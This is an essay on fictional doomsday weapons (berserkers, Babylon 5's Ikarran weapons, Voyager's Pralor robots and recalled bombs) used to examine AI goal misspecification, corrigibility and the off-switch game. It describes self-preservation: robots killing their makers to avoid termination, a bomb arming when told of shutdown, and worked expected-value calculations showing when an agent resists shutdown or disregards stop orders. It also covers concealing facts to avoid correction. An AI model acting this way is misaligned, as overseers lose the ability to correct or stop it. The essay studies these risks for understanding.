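Saberhagen tells readers almost nothing about the makers in the first story. In later stories they are the Builders, slender beings with a single eye stretching across the upper face, who built the berserkers to exterminate their enemy, the Red Race. *The Berserker Saga*, a page on Saberhagen's official website, dates the machines' release to fifty thousand years ago. The berserkers wiped out the Red Race and then the Builders before spreading across the galaxy.

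Summaries of the series disagree about why the Builders died. Skulls in the Stars' review *Fred Saberhagen's Berserker* describes doomsday weapons that eliminated both sides by following their programming exactly. On this account, the Builders died because the order, as given, was broad enough to include them.

According to a Kirkus review of a 2003 novel in the series, the Builders programmed the machines to kill the enemy species. The Builders and their enemies both died out, and the machines now kill any life they find. If that is right, the order was once narrower and something changed it. The berserkers would no longer be carrying out their original mission, and the series would be about a fault that spread rather than an abandoned weapon in the full sense.

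In another version, the order was broad, but the Builders had a safeguard against it that failed. A reader in the online discussion *Berserker Q6* (2022) recalls several mentions of safety codes that somebody has since lost. In Saberhagen's *The Berserker Throne* (1985), an exiled prince finds a disabled berserker and convinces himself that he has cracked its control code. In this version, the safeguard would be at fault, much as the broken friend-or-foe identifier is in Miller's "I Made You".

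The stories mostly support the explanation that the makers' order was too broad. "Without a Thought" attributes the command to destroy everything living to the ancient warlords, and a story from 1979 calls it the basic programmed command of all berserkers. A later fault would have had to reach every machine, or arise early enough for the machines to copy it into all their successors. The rival versions come largely from reviews and readers' memories, which are weaker evidence. Still, the same reader in *Berserker Q6* suspects that Saberhagen never quite settled the matter, which fits the fact that he typed the order before he had imagined anyone to give it.

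A few of the Builders survived in suspended animation, so after fifty thousand years the berserkers still haven't killed all of their makers. In the 1993 novel, according to Kirkus Reviews, two groups of humans form an alliance with the surviving Builders. Their survival gives humans a chance to ask the makers what they intended.

### Why a broad order covers the people who gave it

An order to destroy all life includes the Builders because they are alive. A berserker could kill them under that order without malfunctioning, holding a grudge or deciding that they have become the enemy. It would need an extra instruction to spare them.

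The first story suggests how the makers might have overlooked this. They meant to release the machine in enemy territory, where everything it could reach belonged to the enemy, so "destroy life" and "destroy the enemy" would have produced the same attacks. They intended it to attack only the enemy, but they left that limit out of the order and relied on the machine's location to enforce it. Dick's gun has the same flaw, but it stays on its concrete base, while a berserker can travel between stars. Once the berserker had killed everything in the Red Race's territory, its order still applied to life everywhere else.

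The Builders may also have had reasons to leave an exemption out. A berserker that spared Builders would have needed to recognise them, perhaps through the hull of a ship at long range, and the Red Race would have tried hard to look like Builders. A berserker that identified Builders correctly 999 times in 1,000 would still have attacked a million of every billion it examined. Makers who do write an exemption also have to define whom it covers, and if they define it too narrowly, their weapons can still kill them.

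Saberhagen's 1979 story *Some Events at the Templar Radiant* follows Georgicus Sabel, a physicist in an ancient fortress built around a strange source of light called the Radiant. Berserkers once occupied the fortress for centuries, and Sabel secretly revives the brain of a wrecked one to get its recordings of the light from that time. He reasons that the Builders must sometimes have needed to test and repair their machines without being killed, so there should be a way to switch off the killing and leave the memory working.

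Sabel's computer finds a way to disable the berserker's basic command for thirty years by connecting a small cylinder of a caesium compound across two points in the arming mechanism. Thirty years is the isotope's half-life, and after that the command takes effect again. A safer design would make the command itself expire.

With the cylinder in place, the berserker says it is now constrained to answer. Sabel tells it what format his recorder needs and asks for the recordings, but gets a cartridge full of noise. He realises he had described the format but never ordered the machine to use it. On his next visit he orders it to give him the information in intelligible form. He can read the result, but one of the recordings is a fake that leads him into a trap. By the end, the berserker's human allies have dug it out, and one of them has the cylinder in his pocket with a cut wire hanging from it.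 The reader never learns when they removed it, and so can't tell whether the machine deceived Sabel while its command was disabled or only afterwards.

The berserker isn't corrigible in any useful sense. It acknowledges orders, and it once stops trying to restore its own power supply when Sabel tells it to. But switching off its drive to kill him doesn't make it try to help him, so he has to specify everything he wants, and he forgets things.

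An order with no exemptions also puts the weapon at a disadvantage, because every living thing has a reason to fight it. In the 1967 collection *Berserker*, the narrator who links the stories belongs to the Carmpan, a peaceful species that can't bring itself to attack anything. He writes out of gratitude to humans, who defend his world. Humans are the only starfaring species that has kept its old talent for war. Readers in the *Berserker Q6* discussion wondered whether Saberhagen meant this as a lesson, since it makes more war the answer to a war machine nobody can control. One thought he was mostly having fun with military adventure, which seems right, at least for the early stories.

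### What counts as life?

The order also depends on what "life" means, a gap that would remain even if the Builders had really wanted everything dead. In "Mr. Jester" (1966), a newly built berserker is commanded to destroy life but has no definition of it. The only person in a position to deal with the machine is a comedian whom his humourless society has exiled to the edge of its solar system.

The missing definition of life would be difficult to write, as Saberhagen's characters show. *The Berserker Saga* lists Colonel Frank Marcus, most of whose body has been replaced with artificial parts, and the Lady Genevieve, who has lost her body and continues as a computer program. A definition based on living cells would include what is left of Marcus but exclude Genevieve. A definition based on having a mind would include them both, but it would also include the berserkers, which are guided by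 self-aware computers according to the publisher's description of *Berserker*. A definition based on reproduction would include the berserkers too, because by Saberhagen's account they repair and improve themselves in secret bases and build new machines there.

Any test for life based on activity could miss people in suspended animation, because their bodies are almost inactive. A berserker that checked for breathing and movement would overlook the last of the Builders.

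The order to destroy all life doesn't rank some lives above others, but a berserker may still prefer certain victims. Sabel's berserker offers to trade him information for lives to destroy. He has a cage of laboratory animals ready and brings one in, but the machine refuses it because it wants a human. It may be judging which deaths will help it kill more later, or it may simply be haggling, since it knows that Sabel wants something badly.

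### Goodlife

Some people work for the berserkers, and the machines call them goodlife. No life is good under the berserkers' order, but the order gives no deadline, so a berserker can leave a person alive for now if that person will help it kill others. The fortress in the 1979 story has about a hundred thousand inhabitants. If sparing half a dozen collaborators gives the machine a chance to kill the rest, it gains far more than it loses, because its only measure of success is how much life it destroys.

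Nothing protects the collaborators once they stop being useful. When the berserker in "Without a Thought" offers Del the game, it is careful to promise only that it won't kill him right away.

Goodlife serve the berserkers for various reasons. In "Goodlife", published in December 1963, a berserker has kept a man alive since he was a small child and taught him to hate humans. When it captures a man and a woman, he is drawn to them. Dark Worlds Quarterly considers this story the point where the series really gets going, because its power comes from emotion, while the first story relied on a puzzle. Other goodlife serve out of fear. TV Tropes compares them to quislings and says the alternative is being skinned alive as an example to others.

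In *Berserker's Planet* (1975), a cult on the planet Hunter's World worships Death as the only good and holds tournaments in which the contestants fight to the death. The power behind the cult is a disabled berserker. It can no longer destroy a planet, so it carries out its order by having the contestants kill one another.

Sabel's berserker starts with even fewer resources. When he first switches it on, its brain lies in pieces on his workbenches behind curtains of force, and he judges that it couldn't take control of enough weaponry to kill a mouse. He guards against every physical route he can think of. But he also carries the brain back to its body and gives it a small power supply, meant to support only memory and communication, which it uses to call for help. Its followers distract him with a prostitute posing as a legendary queen who has slept for centuries in a life-support chamber,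 and free the machine while he is busy with her.

Sabel wants data and doesn't want anybody dead. He tells himself that scientific truth matters more than he does. When the authorities seem likely to find his first recording, he hides it in the apartment of a dancer he has just met. The authorities arrest her and search her memory by force, her roommate kills herself, and Sabel decides that coming forward would be pointless. The leader of the goodlife tells him that he too has served. Under the fortress's law, willing service to the berserkers carries the death penalty, and even possessing working parts counts as evidence of it. The law no longer looks harsh on the last page, when the guards have stunned Sabel and the goodlife, and Sabel, lying helpless on the ground, hears the machine approaching through the rock. He tries to warn the officer in charge, who only looks amused.

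### Before and after the berserkers

Saberhagen explained in *The Berserker Story* that he hadn't known of any predecessors when he wrote his opening paragraph, but he accepted that Sturgeon's "There Is No Defense" had probably used the idea in 1948. Sturgeon's Invader has the same order as the berserkers. A. E. van Vogt's "Dormant", from the same year, is about a robot bomb that lies inert for ages, wakes on a Pacific island, remembers its purpose and explodes. Clarke's Mad Mind is as destructive as any of them, but no one ordered it to destroy anything.

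The Invader is a single ship in a single story, and Saberhagen's main addition was to make the machines numerous and able to replace their losses. When Pohl read "Stone Place" in 1965, he worried that Saberhagen had finished off the berserkers, but the survivors could always build more, which makes them hard to use up as villains. One explanation of why we have not detected other civilizations in the galaxy is now named after them.

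The best-known machine of this kind on television is in "The Doomsday Machine", a 1967 *Star Trek* episode. It eats planets, and Captain Kirk guesses that its makers built it as a bluff, a weapon that could destroy both sides in a war and that they never meant to use. If he is right, they deliberately gave it no exemptions, because a weapon that spared its own side would have frightened the enemy less.

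Critics have often traced the Star Trek episode "The Doomsday Machine" to Saberhagen. Its writer, Norman Spinrad, denies this in the StarTrek.com interview *"Doomsday" & More With Norman Spinrad, Part 1*. He says that he had *Moby-Dick* in mind, with a starship commander in place of Ahab, and that he reworked an unpublished novelette he had written before the berserkers appeared. He pictured the weapon as something that might be either a machine or an artificial organism, and drew it with tentacles. The production couldn't afford that and filmed what he calls a wind sock dipped in cement. Spinrad concedes that the result looked more like a berserker than what he had scripted.

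Spinrad said this about 45 years later, and an unpublished novelette is hard to check. But Saberhagen himself came up with a doomsday machine left over from a past war without knowing that Sturgeon had done it fourteen years before, which makes Spinrad's denial easier to believe.

Later writers have changed the machines' orders more than the machines themselves. The omegas in Jack McDevitt's *Cauldron* (2007) ravage the galaxy, but the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls them accidental berserkers, whose violence turns out to be a cry for help. Alastair Reynolds's Inhibitors, which first appear in *Revelation Space* (2000), also exterminate intelligent species, but the same entry says they are following a very long-term plan that may be benevolent. If it is, the Inhibitors could be doing exactly what their makers intended, though people on a planet under attack would have no way to know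 this.

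## Weapons that killed their own makers: "Infection" and "Prototype"

The berserkers' order to destroy life did not exempt the people who gave it. In "Infection", a 1994 episode of *Babylon 5*, the makers wrote an exemption for themselves, but nobody qualified for it, so their weapons killed them too. The robots in "Prototype", a 1996 episode of *Star Trek: Voyager*, knew who their makers were and killed them for trying to end a war.

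### A standard that nobody met

In "Infection", the archaeologist Vance Hendricks brings artefacts from the dead planet Ikarra VII to the station. His assistant, Nelson Drake, murders a guard to get them past inspection. According to *Episode Review of Babylon 5 Season 1* (2009), one of the devices then attaches itself to Drake's chest and grows living armour around him, with an energy weapon at the end of one arm. He says "protect!" as he shoots the station's doctor, Stephen Franklin, and goes through the station killing people. The security teams' guns have no effect on him.

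Franklin recovers the weapon's history from the memory of another artefact. In *Doctor Stephen Franklin's Description of the Ikarrans and their Organic Technology Weapons*, Newman transcribes the scene in which Franklin explains it. Invaders had attacked Ikarra half a dozen times, each attack deadlier than the last. The Ikarrans wanted a living weapon that could think for itself and adapt to anything. An artificial mind would have taken years to develop, so they copied the brainwave patterns of one of their researchers into the machines. To keep enemies from tricking the weapons with false instructions, they hard-wired them to respond only to a "pure" Ikarran.

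A coalition of religious fanatics and military extremists ran the government and decided what "pure" meant. Franklin says they based the standard on ideology rather than science, and the station's commander, Jeffrey Sinclair, compares it to the Nazi ideal of the perfect Aryan. At the next invasion the Ikarrans released eleven machines, which defeated the invaders by killing anything that didn't match the profile. Then the machines killed the Ikarrans for the slightest deviation until none were left. With nobody to maintain them, the eleven fell apart over the following centuries. The weapon on the station is the twelfth, still protecting the Ikarrans' world, which has been dead for a thousand years.

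Franklin says no Ikarran passed because no one is pure. The episode doesn't describe the profile in detail, but some arithmetic shows how a standard can look reasonable on every point and still exclude a whole species. If the profile listed 100 unrelated traits, and 99 percent of Ikarrans fell within the permitted range for each one, 37 percent would pass on all of them. With 1,000 traits, only one in 23,000 would pass, and with 2,000, about one in 540 million.

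The government could have found the mistake by asking a finished machine whether it recognised the head of state. Presumably the rulers never doubted that they met their own standard. In Franklin's account, the machines finished off the invaders before they turned on the Ikarrans, so they may have looked like a great success while the invasion lasted.

The standard determined both whose orders the weapons obeyed and whom they left alive. A single bad definition started the killing and also made it impossible to stop because, as TV Tropes' *Recap / Babylon Five S 01 E 04 Infection* points out, the weapons would accept commands from no one. If the Ikarrans had given the machines a list of named officers to obey, the definition of purity would still have led to deaths, but someone could have ordered the machines to stop. The makers did have a reason for their choice, since an enemy can steal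 a password or impersonate an officer but can't easily fake an Ikarran body.

Everything else about the weapons worked. They fought well, they weren't fooled, and they accurately detected deviations from the profile. Better guns or sharper senses would only have killed the Ikarrans sooner. The rulers wrote a definition that distinguished between Ikarrans, even though the invaders came from other worlds and a crude test could probably have identified them as aliens.

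The makers' intentions are less clear. Most Ikarrans presumably wanted protection from invaders. The fanatics may also have been glad to see the weapons kill Ikarrans they considered impure. If so, the early part of the massacre was what they wanted, and the weapons went against their wishes only by continuing. J. Michael Straczynski, who wrote the episode, has said he wanted to show that ideas about purity are impractical, because nobody is pure if you follow them to their conclusion. He has also called the episode one of the weakest of the season. He had meant it to be about the kind of people who would build, sell or confiscate such a machine, and thought that putting an actor in a monster suit had made it about the monster. At the end of the episode, officers from Earth's military arrive to confiscate the artefacts.

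### How Sinclair stops the twelfth weapon

Sinclair plans to lure the weapon into an airlock and blow it into space. He taunts it into following him by saying that the Ikarrans are dead and that its own kind killed them. When it starts to answer him, he delays the order to open the airlock and urges it to look into Drake's memories. As a review in the online magazine Reactor explains, Drake has been to Ikarra VII, so he remembers what the planet looks like now. The weapon looks, falls to its knees and begs for forgiveness. Then it tears the device out of its own chest, and Drake survives.

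Sinclair isn't Ikarran, so the weapon has no reason to obey or believe him. He gets round this by pointing it to evidence it can check for itself, the memory of Ikarra in the mind of the man it happened to take over. An enemy could lie about the state of Ikarra, but would have had great trouble planting a false memory in that man. Laumer's Bolo on New Devon had no such source of information, and only its old commander could stop it.

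Why the memory makes the weapon stop is less clear. If its goal were to kill everyone impure, a planet with nobody left on it would count as a success. The sight would be a disaster only if the weapon's goal were to protect Ikarra and it had been using the profile to decide who counted as an Ikarran. Its cry of "protect!" fits this reading. The other possibility is that Sinclair reaches the researcher whose mind the makers copied. Franklin had found a complete personality in the machine, although he thought the programming had entirely taken it over. The weapon also begs for forgiveness, which sounds more like a person than a program that has noticed an error.

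The other eleven weapons had the same programming, and presumably a copied mind as well. They saw the dead planet for themselves, but Franklin says they broke down from neglect and mentions no remorse. Perhaps they needed someone to make the argument to them, and by then they had killed everyone who could. The 2009 review describes the scene as very similar to those in which Captain Kirk of *Star Trek* out-argues a computer. The ending is satisfying, but it gives little reason to expect that a real machine with a bad definition would abandon that definition when shown the consequences.

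### Robots that refused a truce

In "Prototype", the starship Voyager picks up a damaged humanoid robot, and the chief engineer, B'Elanna Torres, revives it with plasma from the ship's engines. The robot is Automated Personnel Unit 3947, which has been in service for 1,314,807 hours, or about 150 years, according to *Prototype (episode)*, a scene-by-scene account on the *Star Trek* wiki Memory Alpha. A people called the Pralor built it. It calls them the Builders, also Saberhagen's name for the makers of the berserkers, and tells Torres that they no longer exist. Thousands of units outlived the Builders but are wearing out. Unit 3947 wants Torres to make a new power module so that the robots can increase their numbers.

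The robots can't build new units themselves. They can replace a lost arm, because most of their parts are interchangeable and they can copy any part they can see. But each power module has its own energy signature, and even an exact copy of a working module won't run a new robot. None of the units on the ship knows anything about design, so they can't solve the problem.

Torres wants to help, but Captain Janeway forbids it under the Prime Directive, Starfleet's rule against interfering with other civilisations. Janeway adds that they know almost nothing about the robots or their builders. 3947 then stuns Torres and carries her off to its ship. When Voyager attacks to get her back, the robots nearly destroy it, and Torres agrees to build a prototype if they cease fire. She succeeds by designing a standard module that will power any unit. The new robot sits up and says it is ready to accept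 programming.

A second ship then attacks, crewed by almost identical robots in a different colour. The Cravic, the Pralor's enemies, had built their own robot army. Torres suggests asking the Cravic to call off their machines, but 3947 tells her that the Cravic are extinct too. She asks why the two peoples never made peace. 3947 replies that they did, and that the robots killed them for trying to stop the fighting.

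The robot 3947 explains that when the war was about to end, the Builders had no further use for the robots and tried to terminate them. That made the Builders the enemy, which the robots are programmed to destroy. TrekCore's *Prototype Synopsis*, which reprints the summary from the official *Star Trek* website, says more simply that the makers on both sides had programmed their robots for victory.

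Published versions of 3947's speech differ by one important word. The Builders "attempted" to terminate the robots in Memory Alpha's version, but "intended" to in the version given in the m0vie blog's *Star Trek* (2016). If the blog is right, the robots may have struck before anyone tried to switch them off. Even in Memory Alpha's version, they anticipated the end of the war. A machine that expects to be shut down can act before anyone tries, and acting early will usually give it a better chance.

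As the ships fight, Torres realises that the Pralor must have given each module its own code on purpose, so that the robots could never multiply and overpower their makers. She has just removed that safeguard, and 3947 predicts that the Pralor units will soon outnumber the Cravic ones and win. Torres grabs a tool and stabs the prototype, which short-circuits. 3947 knocks her down with an electric shock and tells her she will build another. A shuttle from Voyager beams her out, and the two robot ships go on fighting.

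Torres's theory about the codes is good, although nobody is alive to confirm it. The Pralor might also have wanted to keep the Cravic from fitting captured modules into their own nearly identical robots. The codes didn't save the Pralor, since the robots they already had were enough to kill them. But the codes did limit the war, because every robot that wears out or gets blown up brings it closer to an end. Torres had nearly removed that limit for one side.

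### Who counts as an enemy

The Ikarran weapons classified people by their bodies, so nothing an Ikarran did could change the result, whereas the Pralor robots judge them by their conduct. The robot 3947 regards Janeway and everyone who follows her orders as enemies because they fired on its ship, but it doesn't count Torres as one, and it vouches for her to its commander. When Voyager and its shuttle are leaving and no longer in the way, the robots on both sides ignore them.

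This rule sounds more sensible, and it probably kept the Pralor safe for most of the war. It failed them as soon as they wanted to stop the fighting, because anyone who tried to stop the robots became an enemy.

3947 also says that destroying the enemy is necessary for the robots' survival. The m0vie blog reads the episode mainly as an allegory of the nuclear arms race, but suggests that the robots could also stand for a military establishment that resists peace because peace would make it redundant, as some critics said of the United States after the Cold War. If survival were the robots' main goal, "Prototype" would be closer to a story about a robot rebellion than to one about an abandoned weapon.

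The robots' later behaviour, however, suggests that they want to survive because they can't win otherwise. Nobody is left who wants to switch them off, and they are running out of working units. Machines that cared most about surviving would have a strong reason to stop shooting at one another and share their spare parts. Distrust might prevent this, but when the prototype works, 3947 talks about outnumbering the Cravic units and winning.

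### Why almost any goal is a reason to resist shutdown

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a general argument of this kind in a 2008 paper, "The Basic AI Drives". He argued that a chess-playing machine will resist being turned off unless its designers take special care, because it can't win games while it is off. It doesn't need a fear of death or a wish for power to do this. "Corrigibility", a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, built on similar reasoning.

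Invented numbers can illustrate the Pralor robots' decision. Suppose a robot values only victory over the Cravic, so it chooses whichever option makes victory more likely. If the robots let the Pralor switch them off, it estimates a 1 percent chance that their side wins through some freak event. If they resist, it estimates a 30 percent chance of beating the Pralor and then a 50 percent chance of beating the Cravic, or 15 percent overall, so it resists. It would still resist if the chance of beating the Pralor were only 5 percent, because the overall chance would be 2.5 percent, still above 1 percent. Switching off would be the better choice only if the chance of beating the Pralor fell below 2 percent.

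This calculation includes neither the truce nor the lives of the Pralor. It would be much the same for a robot whose only goal was to grow wheat, because the robot would grow less wheat if somebody switched it off.

The argument covers almost any goal, with some exceptions. A machine ordered to guard a bridge until sunset loses nothing if its makers switch it off at nightfall. A machine that expects them to replace it with a better one with the same goal may even prefer to be switched off. The reason to resist can also be outweighed. If the robot also dislikes killing the Pralor, and counts their destruction as half as bad as victory is good, then its 30 percent chance of destroying them lowers the expected value of resisting by 0.15, from 0.15 to zero. Switching off is now slightly better, at 0.01.

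That margin is small, though. Suppose somebody like Torres shows the robots how to build reinforcements, and their chance of beating the Cravic once the Pralor are out of the way rises from 50 to 80 percent. Resisting is now worth 0.24 minus 0.15, or 0.09, so the robot goes to war with its makers, even though it cares about them exactly as much as before. A machine that gives way only because the odds are poor may stop giving way when they improve, and its makers may not know whether they have that kind of machine.

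Changing the machine's goal is difficult for the same reason as switching it off. Suppose the Pralor offer to reprogram their robots to keep the peace, which the robots would do very well. A robot that values only victory still gives this future a score of about 0.01, because robots that keep the peace don't win wars. It judges the offer by the goal it already has. Its makers had their best opportunity to choose a different goal before they gave it that one. The prototype has no programming yet and is still asking for some when Torres stabs it. It doesn't defend itself, while 3947, which does have a goal, attacks her at once.

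A machine that stands to lose from being corrected also has a reason to hide whatever might lead to the correction. In Reactor's *Star Trek* (2020), Keith DeCandido notes that 3947 withholds important facts from Torres, above all that the robots killed the Builders for trying to make peace. It admits this only after the prototype works, when it is too late for her to refuse to help. It may not have planned this, because it answers frankly when she finally asks the right question. But if she had asked on Voyager, lying would have served the robots' interests.

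The revelation disappointed some readers of DeCandido's review. One disliked the moral that the robots are evil and must be destroyed, and another complained that the episode sets up a hard choice and then makes one side plainly right. But the robots don't have to be evil for the plot to work. 3947 is courteous, grateful for its repairs and apparently fond of Torres. The trouble arises because the Pralor told it to win without telling it that they might change their minds.

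### A machine that isn't sure what its makers want

One proposed remedy is to build that possibility into the machine. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, studies this idea with a simple model. A robot aims to do what a human wants but isn't certain what that is. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

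Suppose a Pralor robot is considering an attack. The attack is worth 10 to the Pralor if they still want the war and -20 if they have made peace. Doing nothing is worth 0. The robot thinks there is a 70 percent chance that they still want the war.

If the robot attacks without asking, the average result is 0.7 × 10 minus 0.3 × 20, which is 1. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it asks and waits, the Pralor will approve the attack when they want it and stop it when they don't, so the average result is 0.7 × 10, or 7. Waiting is the best choice because it avoids the 6 points of expected harm from attacking without asking. A robot like this has a reason to protect its off switch, since the person holding the switch knows whether the attack is wanted and the robot doesn't.

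This takes two changes to the original robot. It has to be uncertain about what the Pralor want, and it has to care about what they want. A robot that values only victory would still resist even if it were completely unsure of its makers' wishes, because those wishes wouldn't affect how it judges outcomes.

The benefit of asking permission shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If it is sure that the Pralor want the war, attacking at once and waiting for permission are both worth 10, so it gains nothing by asking. If the Pralor sometimes made mistakes, it could lose by asking, which leads to the main objection. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too certain of what the human wants, and knows the human is irrational, has less incentive to let itself be switched off. But a robot that is too uncertain keeps deferring and is too inefficient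 to be much use.

Suppose the Pralor give the wrong answer one time in ten, whichever answer is right. If the robot is 70 percent certain that they want the war, waiting is now worth 5.7, still far better than attacking without asking. At 99 percent, attacking at once is worth 9.7 and waiting only about 8.9, so the robot attacks without asking its makers. Attacking at once becomes the better choice when the odds that they want the war pass 18 to 1, or about 95 percent.

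Suppose a robot believes the odds are exactly 18 to 1 that the Pralor want war, and then receives an order to stop. The Pralor are nine times as likely to send that order if they want peace as if they want war, so the odds fall to 2 to 1. At those odds, a two-thirds chance of gaining 10 points exactly balances a one-third chance of losing 20. Any robot that starts out more confident will conclude that the order is probably a mistake and attack. It has no reason to ask first, because it would ignore the answer "no". The robot believes it is acting entirely for the Pralor's benefit, but they can't stop it, just as they couldn't stop 3947.

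*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version of the game where the human first communicates a preference and the robot uses it to estimate what the human values. If the human is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch. If the human's rationality is limited, as any real person's is, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human values. The paper concludes that developers shouldn't build AI systems on learning models that don't account for uncertainty. But a little uncertainty isn't always enough, since the robot in the example above is only 99 percent sure and still attacks.

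A robot that has fought for its makers for decades, with their approval every time, has good reason to think it knows what they want. Unless its designers have taught it that people change their minds, it will be most confident and least willing to listen just when they decide to make peace. If it misunderstood their wishes early on, it may grow confident in that mistake. Designers can deliberately keep a robot doubtful, but the Pralor and the Cravic were both trying to win, and a war robot that asks permission before every shot will probably lose to one that doesn't.

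The game also assumes that a human is at the switch and that the robot can identify that person. The Pralor were alive when they tried to stop their robots, so a robot like the one in the game would have had somebody to defer to. The Ikarran weapons would have had nobody from the first day, because no Ikarran counted as pure. A weapon that waited for permission would have stood idle while the invaders landed. After half a dozen invasions, the Ikarrans would have had strong reason to build one that didn't wait.

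## Weapons that cannot be called back: "Dreadnought", "Warhead" and Horizon Zero Dawn

In the Star Trek: Voyager episodes "Dreadnought" (1996) and "Warhead" (1999), the crew order a missile heading for the wrong target to stop. Both missiles refuse because an enemy would send the same order, even though Torres programmed the first one herself and the makers of the second had called it off before Voyager found it.

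### A missile that suspects its programmer

In "Dreadnought", Voyager finds a wrecked automated ship, and Torres recognises the energy signature of the weapon that destroyed it. Reactor recounts the weapon's history. The Cardassians, a military power, built Dreadnought to use against the Maquis, a rebel group that Torres belonged to before she joined Voyager. It carried enough explosive to destroy a moon and got through all the rebels' defences, but its old-fashioned detonator failed. Torres climbed aboard, reprogrammed its computer, gave it her voice and fired it back at the Cardassians without consulting anyone. It disappeared on the way, and the rebels assumed a plasma storm had destroyed it.

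The alien who dragged Voyager 70,000 light years across the galaxy had also taken the missile. It is now approaching Rakosa V, an inhabited planet similar enough to its Cardassian target to fool its computer. The Cardassians built the missile, but Torres gave it its mission, so her intent is what matters. According to TrekToday's *Retro Review*, she meant it to blow up a Cardassian fuel depot. She is now close enough to tell it that it has the wrong planet.

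On her first visit, Torres uses her access codes to get aboard. She convinces the missile's computer that it is in a different part of the galaxy, and it stands down. After she returns to Voyager, it powers up again and sets off for Rakosa V, 51 hours away, and her codes no longer work. In *Dreadnought*, a review of the episode, Green (2004) writes only that the missile "appears to shut down" the first time. It may have been pretending, or it may have changed its mind later, but Torres leaves because she takes its answer as proof that it has obeyed.

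When Torres gets back aboard, the missile tells her that the Cardassians have turned her against it. It also dismisses the idea that it has crossed the galaxy. The idea is hard to believe, because the Cardassians had built the missile only two years earlier, according to Jammer's Reviews' *Dreadnought*, and Voyager expects to need about 75 years to cover the same distance. The missile's instruments might have settled the question, but its navigation system is damaged, so it has only Torres's word. The weapon in "Infection", by contrast, could check Sinclair's claim against the memories of a man who had seen its home planet.

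It also has good reason to distrust people who come aboard with new instructions, because that is how it got its present mission. A Cardassian agent who wanted to save the fuel depot would do what Torres is doing.

The missile accepts that she is Torres but doubts whose side she is on. Her codes can't settle this, because she would still know them if she had been captured or had changed sides. Burglar-alarm companies deal with part of this problem by giving customers a second code to use under threat, which seems to switch off the alarm but also calls for help. If Torres had set up a code like that, her use of the ordinary one would have given the missile some evidence that nobody was forcing her. It would not have helped the missile detect that she had willingly changed sides.

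The missile turns off the life support while Torres works. She wakes an old Cardassian program still in its systems, and while that program fights the current one for control, she tries to blow the missile up. The missile then reviews the facts and decides that she is loyal after all, because she is willing to die. Her willingness is good evidence against bribery or a threat to her life, since neither is likely to sway someone who expects to be dead within the hour, but it is poor evidence against a sincere change of allegiance, because people die for causes they have converted to. It also doesn't show where the missile is, since a loyal Torres could be mistaken about that.

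DeCandido, Reactor's reviewer, finds these exchanges much cleverer than the old scenes in which Captain Kirk talks a computer into destroying itself. The missile seems to weigh evidence, but Torres doesn't rely on convincing it. She breaches its containment field, and Voyager's security chief beams her out before the missile explodes. Meanwhile, Janeway has evacuated most of her crew and set Voyager to self-destruct in the missile's path. She stops the countdown with a minute left.

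### A bomb that its makers had already recalled

In "Warhead", Voyager's crew answers a distress call and finds a metal cylinder sticking out of a rock. According to Memory Alpha, it contains an artificial mind that has lost its memory and wonders why it can't feel its arms and legs. The ship's Doctor, who is himself a computer program with a holographic body, befriends it and persuades the others to bring it aboard. Then Janeway finds a crater on the planet where a similar device has exploded.

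The crew try to separate the mind from the bomb. When Harry Kim, who leads the landing party, mentions that they are about to shut it down temporarily, the bomb arms itself, much as the general argument about shutdown would predict. Torres disables the bomb with an electromagnetic pulse, but its mind takes over the Doctor's program and speaks through his body. It remembers that a people called the Druoda sent it to destroy a military installation on Salina Prime, about 2.3 light years away, and threatens to destroy Janeway's ship unless she takes it there.

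The bomb's memory still has gaps, so it makes Kim and Torres reconstruct what they can. They find that the Druoda launched it and 33 others by accident. The war ended about three years earlier, and the bomb received a Druoda order to stand down. It refuses to believe this because it sees no confirmation code with the order, and it suspects that either the enemy forged the message or Kim and Torres forged the memory.

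The encyclopedia article *Warhead (Star Trek: Voyager)* gives a different version, in which the bomb never received the order and the Druoda crash-landed it by remote control. But in TrekCore's *Warhead Synopsis*, which reprints the official summary, the bomb later finds the code in its own memory, which it could hardly do if the order had never arrived.

The bomb rightly suspects the crew of planning to trick it. They feed it false sensor readings to make it think Voyager has entered a minefield. Then they bring in a crew member, Seven of Nine, with fake burns, so she can get close enough to inject its circuits with microscopic machines. The bomb's defences knock her unconscious. Kim still has to convince the bomb that its war is over, after it has caught the crew lying.

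Kim first appeals to the bomb's better nature, pointing out that the Doctor has grown beyond his original programming. The bomb replies that the Doctor is still a doctor and it is still a weapon. Kim then argues that the order's encryption would be extremely hard to tamper with and that the missing code may be in a part of the bomb's memory they haven't recovered. The bomb searches, finds the code and accepts the order. It doesn't have to trust Kim, because he has only told it where to look and the proof itself comes from the Druoda.

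### How suspicious should a bomb be?

If a weapon obeys every recall order, its enemy can disarm it by sending one, but if it obeys none, its makers can't stop it after they discover a mistake. The makers need it to tell true orders from false ones, which is hard without a code, as some invented numbers illustrate.

Suppose the Druoda launch 1,000 bombs during a war. They recall 10 of them, and the enemy sends forged recall orders to 200 of the others. If the forgeries are perfect, the chance that any given order is genuine is 10 in 210, or just under 5 percent. A bomb that reasons correctly from those odds will fly on, so all 10 genuine orders will fail along with the 200 forged ones.

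Now suppose that the Druoda put a code on every genuine order, and that the enemy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having stolen the code for any one bomb. All 10 genuine orders carry the right code, but on average only 0.2 of the 200 forgeries do. The odds that an order with the right code is genuine are 10 to 0.2, or 50 to 1 in favour, so the bomb should turn back.

The code also makes any order that lacks it more suspicious. A bomb with an intact memory can be certain that such an order is a forgery, but the bomb on Voyager can't, because its memory is damaged. If that damage had a one in two chance of hiding the code, 5 of the 10 genuine orders would seem to lack it, as would practically all of the 200 forgeries, so the odds would be 40 to 1 against such an order being genuine. On these figures the bomb is right to refuse at first, and also right to look for the code, because finding it would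 change the odds to 50 to 1 in favour.

Making the code longer protects it from guessing but not from theft. If the enemy had a 1 in 20 chance of stealing it, 10 forgeries would carry the right code, as many as the genuine orders, and an order with the right code would again be as likely to be forged as genuine.

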